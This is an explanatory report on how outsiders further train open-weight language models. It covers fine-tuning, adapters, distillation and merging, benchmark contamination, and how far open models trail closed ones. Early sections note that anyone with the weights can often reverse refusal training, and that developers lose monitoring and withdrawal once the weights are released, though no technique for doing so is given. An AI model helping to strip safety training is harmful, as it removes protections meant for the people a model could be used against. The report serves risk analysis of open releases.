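# What decentralized post-training can add to open-weight models, and what safety training it can remove

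## Open weights, post-training and how gains are measured

Decentralized post-training is the further training of a publicly available AI model by anyone other than the company that made it, from hobbyists with one graphics card to firms with data centers. They start with the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that are set during training and determine how a language model responds to a text. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model through a programming interface, or API. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

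A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general models from scratch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, while the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of theirs. Once weights are public, outsiders can make the model more capable, and they can also undo its safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Both possibilities affect whether a developer should publish the weights.

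An open-weight release provides less than open source in the usual sense. Developers who publish weights mostly withhold the training data and pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An outsider can therefore change a finished model but can rarely rebuild it.

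### What a download allows

An API customer sends text and gets text back. The provider picks the model version, can log and filter the exchange, and can close the account. Some providers also sell further training on the customer's examples, but they keep the trained copy on their own machines. People who hold the weights can run the model without sending data to anyone, train it on whatever they like, and study or edit its internals. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that providers cannot change or retire a model that users run themselves, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights.

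A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can monitor for misuse, fix safeguards when someone finds a flaw, ban users, or withdraw the model. AISI says the developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. Refusal training remains in the released model, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. This creates a "safety gap" between what the model will do with its safety training and what it will do without it.

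A company can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot close an open one, because every downloaded copy and everything others have built from those copies works without the company's help. Patching a hosted model fixes it for every API user, whereas a corrected set of open weights helps only the people who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues stress that the developer of an open model also cannot see who runs it or for what, or trace a particular misuse back to its source. Researchers are working on watermarks and fingerprints that would identify models derived from the original, but these are harder to preserve once other people can retrain the model.

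### The main kinds of training

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, step by step, to make it better at predicting the next fragment in an enormous body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller set of selected examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, which takes a lot of memory. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) needs less memory because it leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on. If a layer multiplies its input by a d × d matrix W, the adapter adds a correction BA, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is far smaller than d. Training then adjusts 2dr numbers instead of d². With d = 4,096 and r = 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. The finished adapter is a small file that people can share separately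 from the model.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a program that checks the answer, which works for arithmetic or code with tests but works badly for essays. Automatic checking can make training much more effective. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a small model learned from a larger model's solutions to programming puzzles. Its score rose by 14 percentage points when it learned from unchecked solutions, and by 30.7 when a Python interpreter verified them first. The experiment used fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning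 with verifiable rewards also benefits from automatic checking.

In distillation, a student model learns from a larger teacher model's outputs, as the small model did there. The student can learn the teacher's worked reasoning as well as its answers. Davidson and colleagues note that distillation cannot improve the best model in existence, because it needs a better model as the teacher.

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained models into a single model. The simplest method averages each weight across the models. Merging needs little or no further training, but it normally works only when the models were trained from the same base model.

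Any of these methods can raise a test score by teaching the model a new ability or by bringing out one it already had. Researchers call the second elicitation. A score alone rarely shows which happened. The difference matters for outsiders with small budgets, because elicitation can be very cheap but is limited to abilities the model gained in earlier training.

### Who does the training

"Decentralized" refers here to who does the training. Some engineers use the same word for training runs spread over many distant machines, but a company with a single data center counts too, so long as it starts from weights that somebody else published. That takes in actors of very different means, and Tse and colleagues sort them into four tiers:

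- Ordinary users do not modify weights. They run models with existing software and rely on whatever published tricks and tools they can find.
- Skilled developers have a single server or workstation and use publicly available tools for adapters, fine-tuning and model editing.
- Professional teams have the engineering capacity for full fine-tuning, for building agents on top of a model, and for optimizing the whole system.
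- Well-resourced actors have expertise, proprietary data, money and compute comparable to those of the original developer.

Concordia AI and Z.ai drew up these tiers to judge who could misuse a model, but because the tiers sort people by resources, they work equally well for judging who could improve one. People in one tier can also use work done in another. For example, a professional team can modify a model and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download and run with no skill. A public release is available to all four tiers and can't be limited to some of them.

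A model's size limits who can retrain it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill three terabytes of memory, and full fine-tuning needs several times that. Serious retraining of the largest open models is therefore mostly limited to the top two tiers, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from such models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. Skilled developers mostly work on models a hundred or a thousand times smaller.

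### Three meanings of "moving the frontier"

People who say that outside work has "moved the frontier" can mean quite different things by it.

In the most demanding sense, the frontier is the best model of all, open or closed. On December 3, 2026, that was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the Progress Index, a composite of benchmark results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). To move this frontier, an outside team would have to start from public weights and overtake every closed model, including those the labs have not released.

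A team could instead produce the best open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro held that place on the same day, with 337. This bar is lower but still high, because the modified model has to beat the latest open-weight models from its original developer and every rival.

Or the claim may be about the best result on one task, or at one price. A small model can top a mathematics test and be poor at everything else. Open models already compete well on price. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar strength on short cybersecurity tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' list prices. The price advantage is smaller at the top end. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

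Claims of success on a single task are the easiest to support, because the claimant picks the task, and such success is weak evidence of general ability. These claims can still matter most when assessing misuse, since a dangerous skill may be a single task.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test represents a different amount of progress from a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring such gains in a common unit, the training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Calculating this compute-equivalent gain takes four steps.

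1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Apply the enhancement to a model trained with the same compute C and measure the new performance, p\*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that an unenhanced model would have needed to reach p\*.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

The third step is the hard one, because nobody trains a large model just to make this measurement. Researchers usually assume instead that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. If tenfold compute adds 10 points on a benchmark and a fine-tune adds 7, the gain is 10^(7/10), or about 5, meaning that the fine-tune raised the score as much as about five times the training compute would have. More generally, if multiplying compute by k adds s points and an enhancement adds Δ points, the gain is k^(Δ/s). Davidson and colleagues used this formula for a method of checking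 mathematical solutions step by step. Roughly 200 times the compute had raised scores by 20 points, from 52% to 72%, and the method added 8 points, so they estimated the gain at 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Where they could, they avoided the straight-line assumption by finding a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator and a search engine, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the enhancement was worth at least a 20-fold increase in training compute on those benchmarks.

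Davidson and colleagues went through published results in this way and found that most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than five times the training compute, and some more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These are some of their estimates for enhancements that involve training:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training |
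|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% |
| Imitating a stronger model's explanations (Orca) | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% |
| Training on self-written, machine-checked puzzles | over 22 on a coding benchmark | about 0.04% |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | about 5 on science and easier mathematics; over 67 on harder mathematics | about 10% |
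| Training on human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | about 0.3% |

The survey also covered prompting methods and "scaffolding", software that organizes a model's work into steps. Neither requires access to weights, so API customers could also get some of the gains it measured.

Real gains are affordable even for the lower tiers. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000, which a professional team could afford, and 0.01% is $5,000. Compute is only part of the cost, though. The step-by-step checking method used about 0.001% of the original training compute, but it also needed 800,000 human labels, which would take over a thousand hours even at five seconds each.

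The survey is now dated, and its estimates need to be read with care. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves. Two of their thirteen estimates, those for Toolformer and Orca, compare models from different families, which may differ in many ways besides compute. Developers who publish a new method also tend to test it on tasks where it works well. The gains probably do not multiply, so two enhancements that each give a gain of 5 are unlikely to give a gain of 25 when applied to the same task.

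A more basic problem is that a compute-equivalent gain depends on how much extra compute raises the benchmark score, so the figure means little unless the benchmark is named. If the earlier fine-tune also added 7 points on a benchmark where tenfold compute adds only 2, its gain there would count as 10^3.5, or more than 3,000 times the compute, even though the fine-tune is no better. On the straight-line assumption, fine-tuning Google's Minerva model was worth a factor of 5 on one set of mathematics problems and 1,700 on a harder set. Davidson and colleagues themselves found some of their figures implausibly high.

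Many of the models in the survey had received little post-training before someone enhanced them. An outsider in 2026 usually starts from a model that its developer has already post-trained heavily, so they probably have less room to improve it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka measures how far each major open-weight model trails closed models by counting the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3, with no better open model out, the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagships had similar lags at release, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 130. Labs may have reached these scores sooner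 with private models, so the true lags could be longer.

The research group Epoch AI measures the lag with its own composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 the group put open models' average lag at three months, or about 7 index points. For January to May 2026 it found four months and 8 points. Neither these averages nor Raschka's dates suggest that open models are falling steadily behind or about to catch up.

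The estimated lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, matching the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

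The two cyber estimates differ partly because they use different end dates. AISI counts the time between the two models' releases, while Epoch AI counted up to October, about two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It is also uncertain whether open models are weaker on cyber than in general. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model, was level with a closed model from December 2025 overall and with one from February 2026 on cyber, so its lag was shorter on cyber.

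The measured lag of open models may depend more on the choice of test than on the subject tested. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This may be because some open-model developers tune their models, knowingly or not, toward the public tests. If so, lags of three or four months on indices built largely from public benchmarks somewhat understate how far behind open models are.

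All of these figures compare labs with other labs. Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon each trained their own leading open models, and a community fine-tune would count only if it outscored all of those models. The lag also changes when a closed lab releases a new model or an open lab changes a release date, even if no outsider has done anything.

Some of the recent progress came from post-training by the models' own developers. According to Franzen, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Moonshot's own post-trained version of Kimi K3, and by Raschka's count the lag at release fell with that step from 95 days to 64. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and wrote that "every gain comes from post-training", in the announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Both cases are good evidence that post-training can still add a great deal of capability to a base model. Whether people without the developer's data,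 staff and compute can achieve this is a separate question. Answering it requires comparing a modified model first with the public weights it started from, and only then with the best open and closed models of its day.

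## Community fine-tunes and merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Between 2023 and March 2025, anyone could submit an open-weight model to the Open LLM Leaderboard and compare its scores with other models'. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download, ran the leaderboard and tested more than 11,000 models on it. Large developers entered their official releases, but thousands of entries were fine-tunes and merges by hobbyists, academics and small companies. The leaderboard is probably the largest record of what outsiders have done with public weights.

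The leaderboard began with a team at Hugging Face that wanted to reproduce other developers' published scores. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, this was nearly impossible because developers gave no reproducible code and mostly chose prompts and settings that favored their own models. Hugging Face therefore tested every model on the same questions, in the same order and with the same software.

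The first version of the leaderboard scored models on six tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects), HellaSwag (picking the most likely continuation of a passage), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). By June 2024 it had scored about 7,400 models, and models were reaching the human baseline on several of the tests. Hugging Face then opened a second version with six harder tests. It noted that the community made little use of many submissions, including some near the top of the ranking. Several of those had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging.

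### The ceiling set by pretraining compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the leaderboard to estimate how capable post-training can make a base model, given its pretraining compute. They combined about 5,000 existing results with their own tests of some 2,400 open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026.

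1. For each post-trained model, record its test score and the pretraining compute C of its base model. All fine-tunes of one base share the same C.
2. For each level of compute, look for the score that 98% of models fall below. The very best score would be a poor guide, because it rises with the number of attempts and may come from a model trained on the test. One fine-tune of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, got 83% on one test and 48% on another, while the next-best models from the same base got 36% and 8%.
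3. Fit an S-shaped curve to this 98% line: q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz)), where z is the logarithm of C and b cannot be negative. Here y₀ is the lowest level, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set where it happens and how steep it is. To keep the curve near the top of the data, the fitting procedure charges about 0.98 for each point by which a model lies above the curve and 0.02 for each point by which it lies below.
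4. Sort the leaderboard models by date into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. Fit the curve on one period and test it on the next. If the ceiling has not moved, about 98% of the newer models will fall below the old curve. If post-training has improved, more than 2% will break through.

The table gives the estimated ceiling for a base model pretrained with 10^24 operations. That is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 20 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token.

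| Test in the second version | Content | Estimated ceiling | Did the ceiling hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge, with ten answer options | 56% | yes |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | yes |
| BBH | 23 varied reasoning and language tasks | 70% | yes |
| MuSR | long puzzles, such as murder mysteries | 54% | yes |
| IFEval | following exact instructions about format | 83% | rose somewhat, mainly in 2024 |
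| MATH Level 5 | hard competition problems for high schools | 54% | rose, and rose again among newer models |

Results were similar for the 2,400 additional models. The old leaderboard curves still lay above the best new results almost everywhere except on MATH Level 5, where top scores had risen mainly for models with the most pretraining compute and hardly at all for those with little.

Zhang and colleagues also compared post-trained models with base models. The base models already scored close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. A fine-tune can therefore have a large compute-equivalent gain in mathematics and almost none in general knowledge. Much of the gain in mathematics may be elicitation. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that training base models to reason step by step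 brought large gains in mathematics and logic, and attributed much of this to the models following instructions better.

The data do not separate outsiders' work from developers' own post-training, so the ceiling reflects both. It also comes mostly from small models. Zhang and colleagues list the leaderboard's commonly used base models. Of these, Llama 3 8B was the starting point for 633 entries, while all the models with 70 billion parameters or more together account for 102.

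Changes in pretraining could also raise the ceiling. The curves hold the amount of pretraining compute constant but not the quality of the pretraining data, so a new base model trained on more mathematics would push the ceiling up. Pretraining could also contribute to the rise in the estimated ceilings for models with 13 billion parameters, which went from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. This comparison holds only model size constant, and developers have pretrained recent small models on far more text than earlier ones.

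Zhang and colleagues count a curve as reliable if the share of new models below it is within two percentage points of 98%, so up to 4% of new models could beat each of the four stable ceilings, twice as many as expected. A flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The study is good evidence that typical post-training did not lift these scores much, but it could easily miss a few exceptional models.

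### How merging works

Merging let people compete on the leaderboard without paying for a training run. Akiba, Shing and colleagues reported in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) that merged models dominated the ranking by early 2024. Enthusiasts had earlier merged image generators, and for a time the most popular versions of Stable Diffusion were merges. The free software mergekit then made the main methods for merging language models available to anyone.

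When someone averages two models, the shares need not be equal. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' lists of weights, the merged model is

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of the first model.

Task arithmetic works with changes to the weights. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model gives a "task vector", τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base, which records everything that the fine-tuning changed. The person doing the merge then scales the task vectors of several fine-tunes and adds them all to the base:

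θ_new = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

A negative λ subtracts a skill instead of adding one. The following example has three weights where a real model has billions.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics fine-tune | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| Japanese fine-tune | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics task vector | +0.10 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Japanese task vector | 0 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
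| Base plus both task vectors (each λ = 1) | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| Average of the two fine-tunes (λ = 0.5) | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.09 |

Adding both vectors at full strength keeps the mathematics change to weight 1 and the Japanese change to weight 2, while averaging them halves both changes. The two fine-tunes change weight 3 in opposite directions, so either method produces a compromise that may suit neither skill.

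Later methods try to deal with such conflicts. TIES-Merging first resets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, on the assumption that they are noise. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the sum. On weight 3 the changes sum to −0.02, so TIES drops the +0.04, keeps the −0.06 and sets the weight to 0.04. DARE deletes a random share p of the changes and divides the rest by 1 − p to compensate. If p is 0.9, one change in ten remains and is multiplied by ten. Because so few changes remain, those from different models seldom affect the same weight.

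The models need a common ancestor because neurons have no natural order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the network's list of weights without changing its behavior. Two models that started from different random weights will have their neurons in unrelated orders, so averaging them mixes parts that do different jobs. Fine-tunes of one base model inherit its neuron order, and their weights usually stay close to the base model's, so averaging them tends to produce a working model. Some researchers have developed ways to match up neurons before merging unrelated models, but models of different sizes do not have the same number of weights to average.

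Models that share an ancestor may still merge badly. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat, which both descend from Llama 2 but perform much worse when merged.

### Evolutionary merging at Sakana AI

People who merged models in 2023 and 2024 chose the parents and the values of λ largely by intuition. Akiba and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI automated the choice with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many recipes, scores the resulting models on a chosen task, and creates new recipes from the highest-scoring ones. Each recipe combined TIES and DARE and set the mixing strengths separately for each layer.

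In a second search, Akiba and colleagues kept the weights fixed and looked for a new path through the layers of several models, so that text might pass through layer 10 of one model and then layer 14 of another. Hobbyists already built such stacks by hand and called them "frankenmerges". Two 32-layer models and a 60-step path allow about 10^108 possibilities, far too many to search, so the researchers laid out all the layers in a fixed sequence, repeated it a few times, and had the algorithm choose only which layers to include.

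Researchers merged a Japanese language model with models specialized in mathematics to build one that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.5 on a set of Japanese-language tests and beat some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion parameters. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in February 2025.

In this case, merging produced a combination of skills that neither parent had to the same degree, but the conditions were favorable. The team picked parents with complementary strengths, and the search optimized scores on the kind of task the model was built for.

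### Controlled tests of merging

Most public fine-tunes do not complement each other this well. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested merging on public fine-tunes. The researchers downloaded twelve fine-tunes of each of four base models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. They merged random groups of two to twelve fine-tunes with six methods and gave every model the same sixteen tests.

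Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes scored higher than their own base model, and the average fine-tune scored 1.1 points lower. The typical community fine-tune therefore does not improve a model overall, but it can still be useful, since many people fine-tune for a purpose that general tests do not cover.

Merging more than made up the loss. With plain task arithmetic, about half of the merges of two fine-tunes beat the base model, and every merge of six or more did. The average gain was 0.7 points for six fine-tunes and 1.0 for all twelve. For three of the four base models, large merges also beat the best single fine-tune, by 0.8 to 1.7 points with all twelve merged. Large merges never beat the best Llama 3.1 8B fine-tune, which was unusually strong.

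The newer methods did worse. TIES gained between 0.1 and 0.2 points on average. Two recent methods break the task vectors down into their main directions before combining them. When they were used to merge all twelve, the results scored 2.4 and 5.4 points below the base model. Hitit and colleagues link these losses to how far the merged weights had moved from the base. Task arithmetic kept the weights close to the base, which is a reason to expect both safe merges and small gains.

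Merging works better with specialists trained for the purpose. A study by He and colleagues used 40 such specialists, trained from Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each specialized in mathematics, coding, instruction following, multilingual understanding or safety. The researchers merged the five specialists from each base model using each of eight methods, and measured how much of each specialist's performance the merged model kept. When the base models were only pretrained, the best methods kept about 80% of that performance at 2 to 3 billion parameters and over 90% at 8 to 9 billion. When the base models could already follow instructions, the best methods also kept over 90%.

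The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that merged models retain the most when the original models are similar in size, their tasks are related, and the merging method handles conflicts. Hitit and colleagues saw no benefit from conflict-handling methods, probably because their randomly chosen fine-tunes had overlapping and sometimes contradictory aims, and so had no separate skills to protect.

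Keeping 90% of five specialists' skills in one model is useful, but it does not improve any of those skills. He and colleagues trained single models on the data for all five skills together, and these generally performed better than the merges. Merging also saves little money when somebody has to train the specialists first, because training all of them costs about as much as training one model on everything. It saves money when other people have already trained the specialists, as they had for the leaderboard's contributors.

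### Merging and forgetting

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could do before, and merging might help by keeping the weights closer to the base model. He et al. found some support for this. Their merged models kept more general knowledge than models trained on all five skills at once, especially when the merge used a small λ or few changes.

Harmon and colleagues tested the idea on models with much heavier post-training and did not find a reliable benefit. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. An average score can hide such losses, since newly correct answers offset them. From this count, they subtracted the share of questions expected to change from right to wrong through guessing alone. On questions with k options, that share is about (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b), where a is accuracy before training and b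 is accuracy after it. For example, if accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, the share is 2% of the questions.

They then mixed three 7-billion-parameter models with their earlier checkpoints. Adding even a little of the earlier checkpoint lowered the performance of Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, and the drop was severe for OpenThinker3. Mixing improved the original OpenThinker slightly overall but caused moderate forgetting.

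The two studies could both be right, because they tested different kinds of merges. He et al. combined five lightly trained specialists and compared the result with joint training, while Harmon et al. mixed only two checkpoints at a time. Harmon et al. suspect that their checkpoints had drifted further apart than is usual in merging research. If so, merging may limit forgetting after light fine-tuning but fail after the long training runs that now produce the largest gains.

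### Contaminated tests and inherited scores

The leaderboard's tests were public, so their questions could end up in training data, a problem researchers call contamination. According to Hugging Face, some fine-tuning datasets included GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions, so people could train on the tests without knowing it. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), a register of known cases, lists both GSM8K and HellaSwag. Leaks can also be indirect. HellaSwag takes many of its passages from the how-to site WikiHow, and *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, points out that ordinary web data probably contains many of the same pages. Complete test sets in the later training data of the Gaperon models substantially affected their final scores.

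Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) looks for contamination in the model's scores. It tests the model on the original benchmark and on a substitute, such as the same questions reworded or new questions of the same kind. A group of reference models takes both tests to establish what score on the original normally goes with a given score on the substitute. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the substitute, which would normally correspond to 37% on the original. It scores 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

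Using this method, they found inflated scores for the three top leaderboard models they examined, and also for Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 34B, which come from professional developers. Mistral 7B was one of the most popular starting points on the leaderboard, and models built from it started with whatever inflation it had.

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends assuming that any model that reuses another model's weights is as contaminated as its ancestors. Under that rule, one contaminated parent makes a merge suspect, along with every later merge that includes it. To rule out contamination in a model made through more than 20 steps of fine-tuning and merging, somebody would have to check the data used at every step in every branch, and much of that data was never public.

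Picking the best of many variants can also inflate scores, even when nobody has trained on the test. Merging takes so little compute that one person can produce a hundred variants and submit the one that happens to score best. GSM8K has about 1,320 questions, so the score of a model that can solve 70% of such problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If a hundred equally good models were tested and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 3 points too high. The effect is smaller for merges of the same parents, which make many of the same mistakes, but it could still be as large as the one-point gain that Hitit and colleagues measured for merging itself.

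### What survived on new tests

The leaderboard's change of tests in June 2024 gave some indication of which earlier scores reflected real ability. Latent Space's *benchmarks 201* reports that some models moved up or down by as many as 50 places, and gives overfitting to the old tests or contamination as the most likely reason. Hugging Face found that some models with high scores on GSM8K scored almost nothing on MATH Level 5. Neither finding proves contamination, because the new tests were also harder and MATH Level 5 accepts answers only in a strict format.

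Five of the old top ten models kept fairly stable positions on the new tests. Four came from the companies that had pretrained them: Qwen2-72B-Instruct, Llama 3 70B Instruct, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat and Command R+. The fifth was Smaug-72B, which Abacus.AI had fine-tuned from public weights. It came sixth in the first new ranking and was the only model in that top ten not from the company that had pretrained it. That ranking understates what outsiders could do, because Hugging Face began with a handpicked list of models and had so far tested few community submissions.

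Smaug-72B shows that a fine-tune by an outside developer could perform about as well as the best official releases on unfamiliar questions. The leaderboard offers no comparable evidence for the long chains of merges that had filled the old ranking. The later controlled tests, including several from the leaderboard's first version, support only a small gain from merging ordinary public fine-tunes.

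The second version's questions have also been public since 2024, so the rise on MATH Level 5 could itself be partly contamination. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of contamination in 90 results from leading models by using scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems, to predict scores on AIME 2025, a competition held in February 2025. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is mildly reassuring about AIME 2025, but it is little evidence about the older MATH problems, which were available for training before any of the models came out. A better check is a test written after a model's release, because nobody can have trained that model on its questions.

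## Distillation from stronger models

Unlike merging, which recombines what fine-tunes of one base model have already learned, distillation can bring in skills from any stronger model, including a closed one, because the student needs only the teacher's outputs. It produced the cheap reasoning models of early 2025, and in 2026 it became the subject of a dispute over where the leading open-weight models get their abilities.

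### Learning from text and from probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. An API customer normally sees only the tokens it picked. To distill from those, a developer collects prompts, records the teacher's responses, and fine-tunes the student to make each response more probable. For a prompt x and a response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

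L_text = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where q is the student's probability for the token that the teacher wrote. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, applied to examples written by a model. If the response includes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes first, the student learns to predict every token of that too.

Anyone who runs the teacher on their own machines can also read its probability p for every token v in the vocabulary. The student can then learn from all of them:

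L_full = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log [p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)].

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two models' probabilities match. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The full loss at that position is about 0.07, and training lowers it by moving probability from the third word to the other two. Training on text alone gives the student only one word at that position, most often the first, and no information about how the teacher ranked the others.

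Averaged over many responses sampled from the teacher, the text loss equals the full loss plus a term that does not depend on the student. Both methods therefore train the student toward the same probabilities, but the text version needs more examples. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. It also flattened the probabilities by dividing the models' raw scores by a "temperature" T. At T = 2, the teacher's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so unlikely words count for more.

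Training a student model on a teacher's full token probabilities is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. Closed providers reveal at most the probabilities of a few top tokens, so outsiders mainly use this method with open-weight teachers.

In both versions the student studies text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba tried it on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's text. The model initially scored 55.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 competition problems. From that starting point, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours,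 while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

### The imitation models of 2023

In March 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 responses from an OpenAI model and called the result Alpaca. The responses cost them less than $500 and the training less than $100. Vicuna followed within weeks, trained on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Its developers had GPT-4 grade the answers and estimated from those grades that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

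Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT output. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models barely improved on tests with right and wrong answers. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20% to 15% after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, which raters mistook for knowledge.

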